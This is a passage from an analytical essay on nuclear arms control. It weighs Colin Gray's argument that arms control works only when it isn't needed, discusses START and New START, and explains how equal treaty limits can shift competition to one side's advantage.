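The end of the Cold War therefore seems to have been the main cause, and on Russia's side its poverty in the 1990s seems to have been a large part of that. But treaties probably did more than the table suggests. In 1990 each superpower had over 10,000 long-range warheads by START's counting rules. The treaty limited each to 6,000 and let inspectors check. Without it, each might have kept more in case the other did. START also gave Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus a framework for giving up the more than 3,000 long-range Soviet warheads on their territory. They promised to do so in a 1992 protocol to the treaty, and the last of these weapons left for Russia in 1996. And some of the unilateral cuts of 1991 came only weeks after the two presidents signed START, when each already knew a good deal about the other's forces and plans.

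### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control works only where it isn't needed, because rivals who might fight are too hostile to agree on anything important, and by the time they are friendly enough to agree, they no longer need to. The 17 verified agreements of the 1990s fit his argument well, since most came after the end of the rivalry that would have made them valuable.

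But hostility comes in degrees, and Gray's argument leaves little room for governments that want an advantage over each other but also want to avoid a ruinous race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Three of the four agreements that Miars and colleagues score highest are hard for his argument to explain. Washington and Moscow signed the INF Treaty while both still had large armies facing each other in Germany, they signed START while the Soviet Union still existed, and the United States and Iran were bitter enemies when they agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal. Gray could answer that Gorbachev had already begun to end the Cold War by 1987. But that answer would make his claim hard to test, because almost any agreement could then be used as evidence that hostility was fading.

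An agreement made when relations are good can also restrain the parties after relations worsen. By the time Russia removed its extra 350 warheads, ahead of the 2018 deadline, it had annexed Crimea, and relations with Washington were so bad that a new treaty would have been very hard to negotiate. New START stopped working properly after Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, as Gray would have expected, but by then it had provided 11 years of limits and data.

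### Agreements as a way to compete

States also use arms control to gain an advantage over rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims, each based on a different view of why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and militarist culture want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward a first strike want stability. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, which means keeping such states weaker. Rome gained this kind of advantage by disarming Carthage, as did Britain and the United States by getting Japan to accept a 10-to-6 naval ratio in their favor.

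An equal limit can also give one side an advantage. Suppose A and B each have 12 billion dollars to spend. Submarine missiles cost A 1 billion each and B 2 billion, but B can build land-based missiles for 1 billion each. Without a treaty, A builds 12 submarine missiles and B builds 12 land-based ones. If both accept a limit of four land-based missiles, A still has 12 missiles, but B can afford only eight, four on land and four at sea. Both sides still spend the full 12 billion, but the limit has shifted the competition toward submarine missiles, which A builds more cheaply.

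B would want something in return, such as a limit on a weapon that A is good at, which is roughly what Moscow got in the ABM Treaty. People with different aims can also vote for the same treaty and then disagree about its future 20 years later. Supporters of disarmament may accept a modest treaty as a first step, supporters of stability want it to be permanent, and those who seek an advantage may plan to leave once it has served its purpose.

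Maurer's evidence is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of better relations. It also means that a fall in one kind of weapon may overstate a treaty's effect, because states can build other kinds instead, as they did after the naval treaties. It is weaker evidence that arms control is pointless. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost, so a wish for advantage doesn't by itself rule out a deal. Both sides can compete and still prefer to do so more cheaply or safely.
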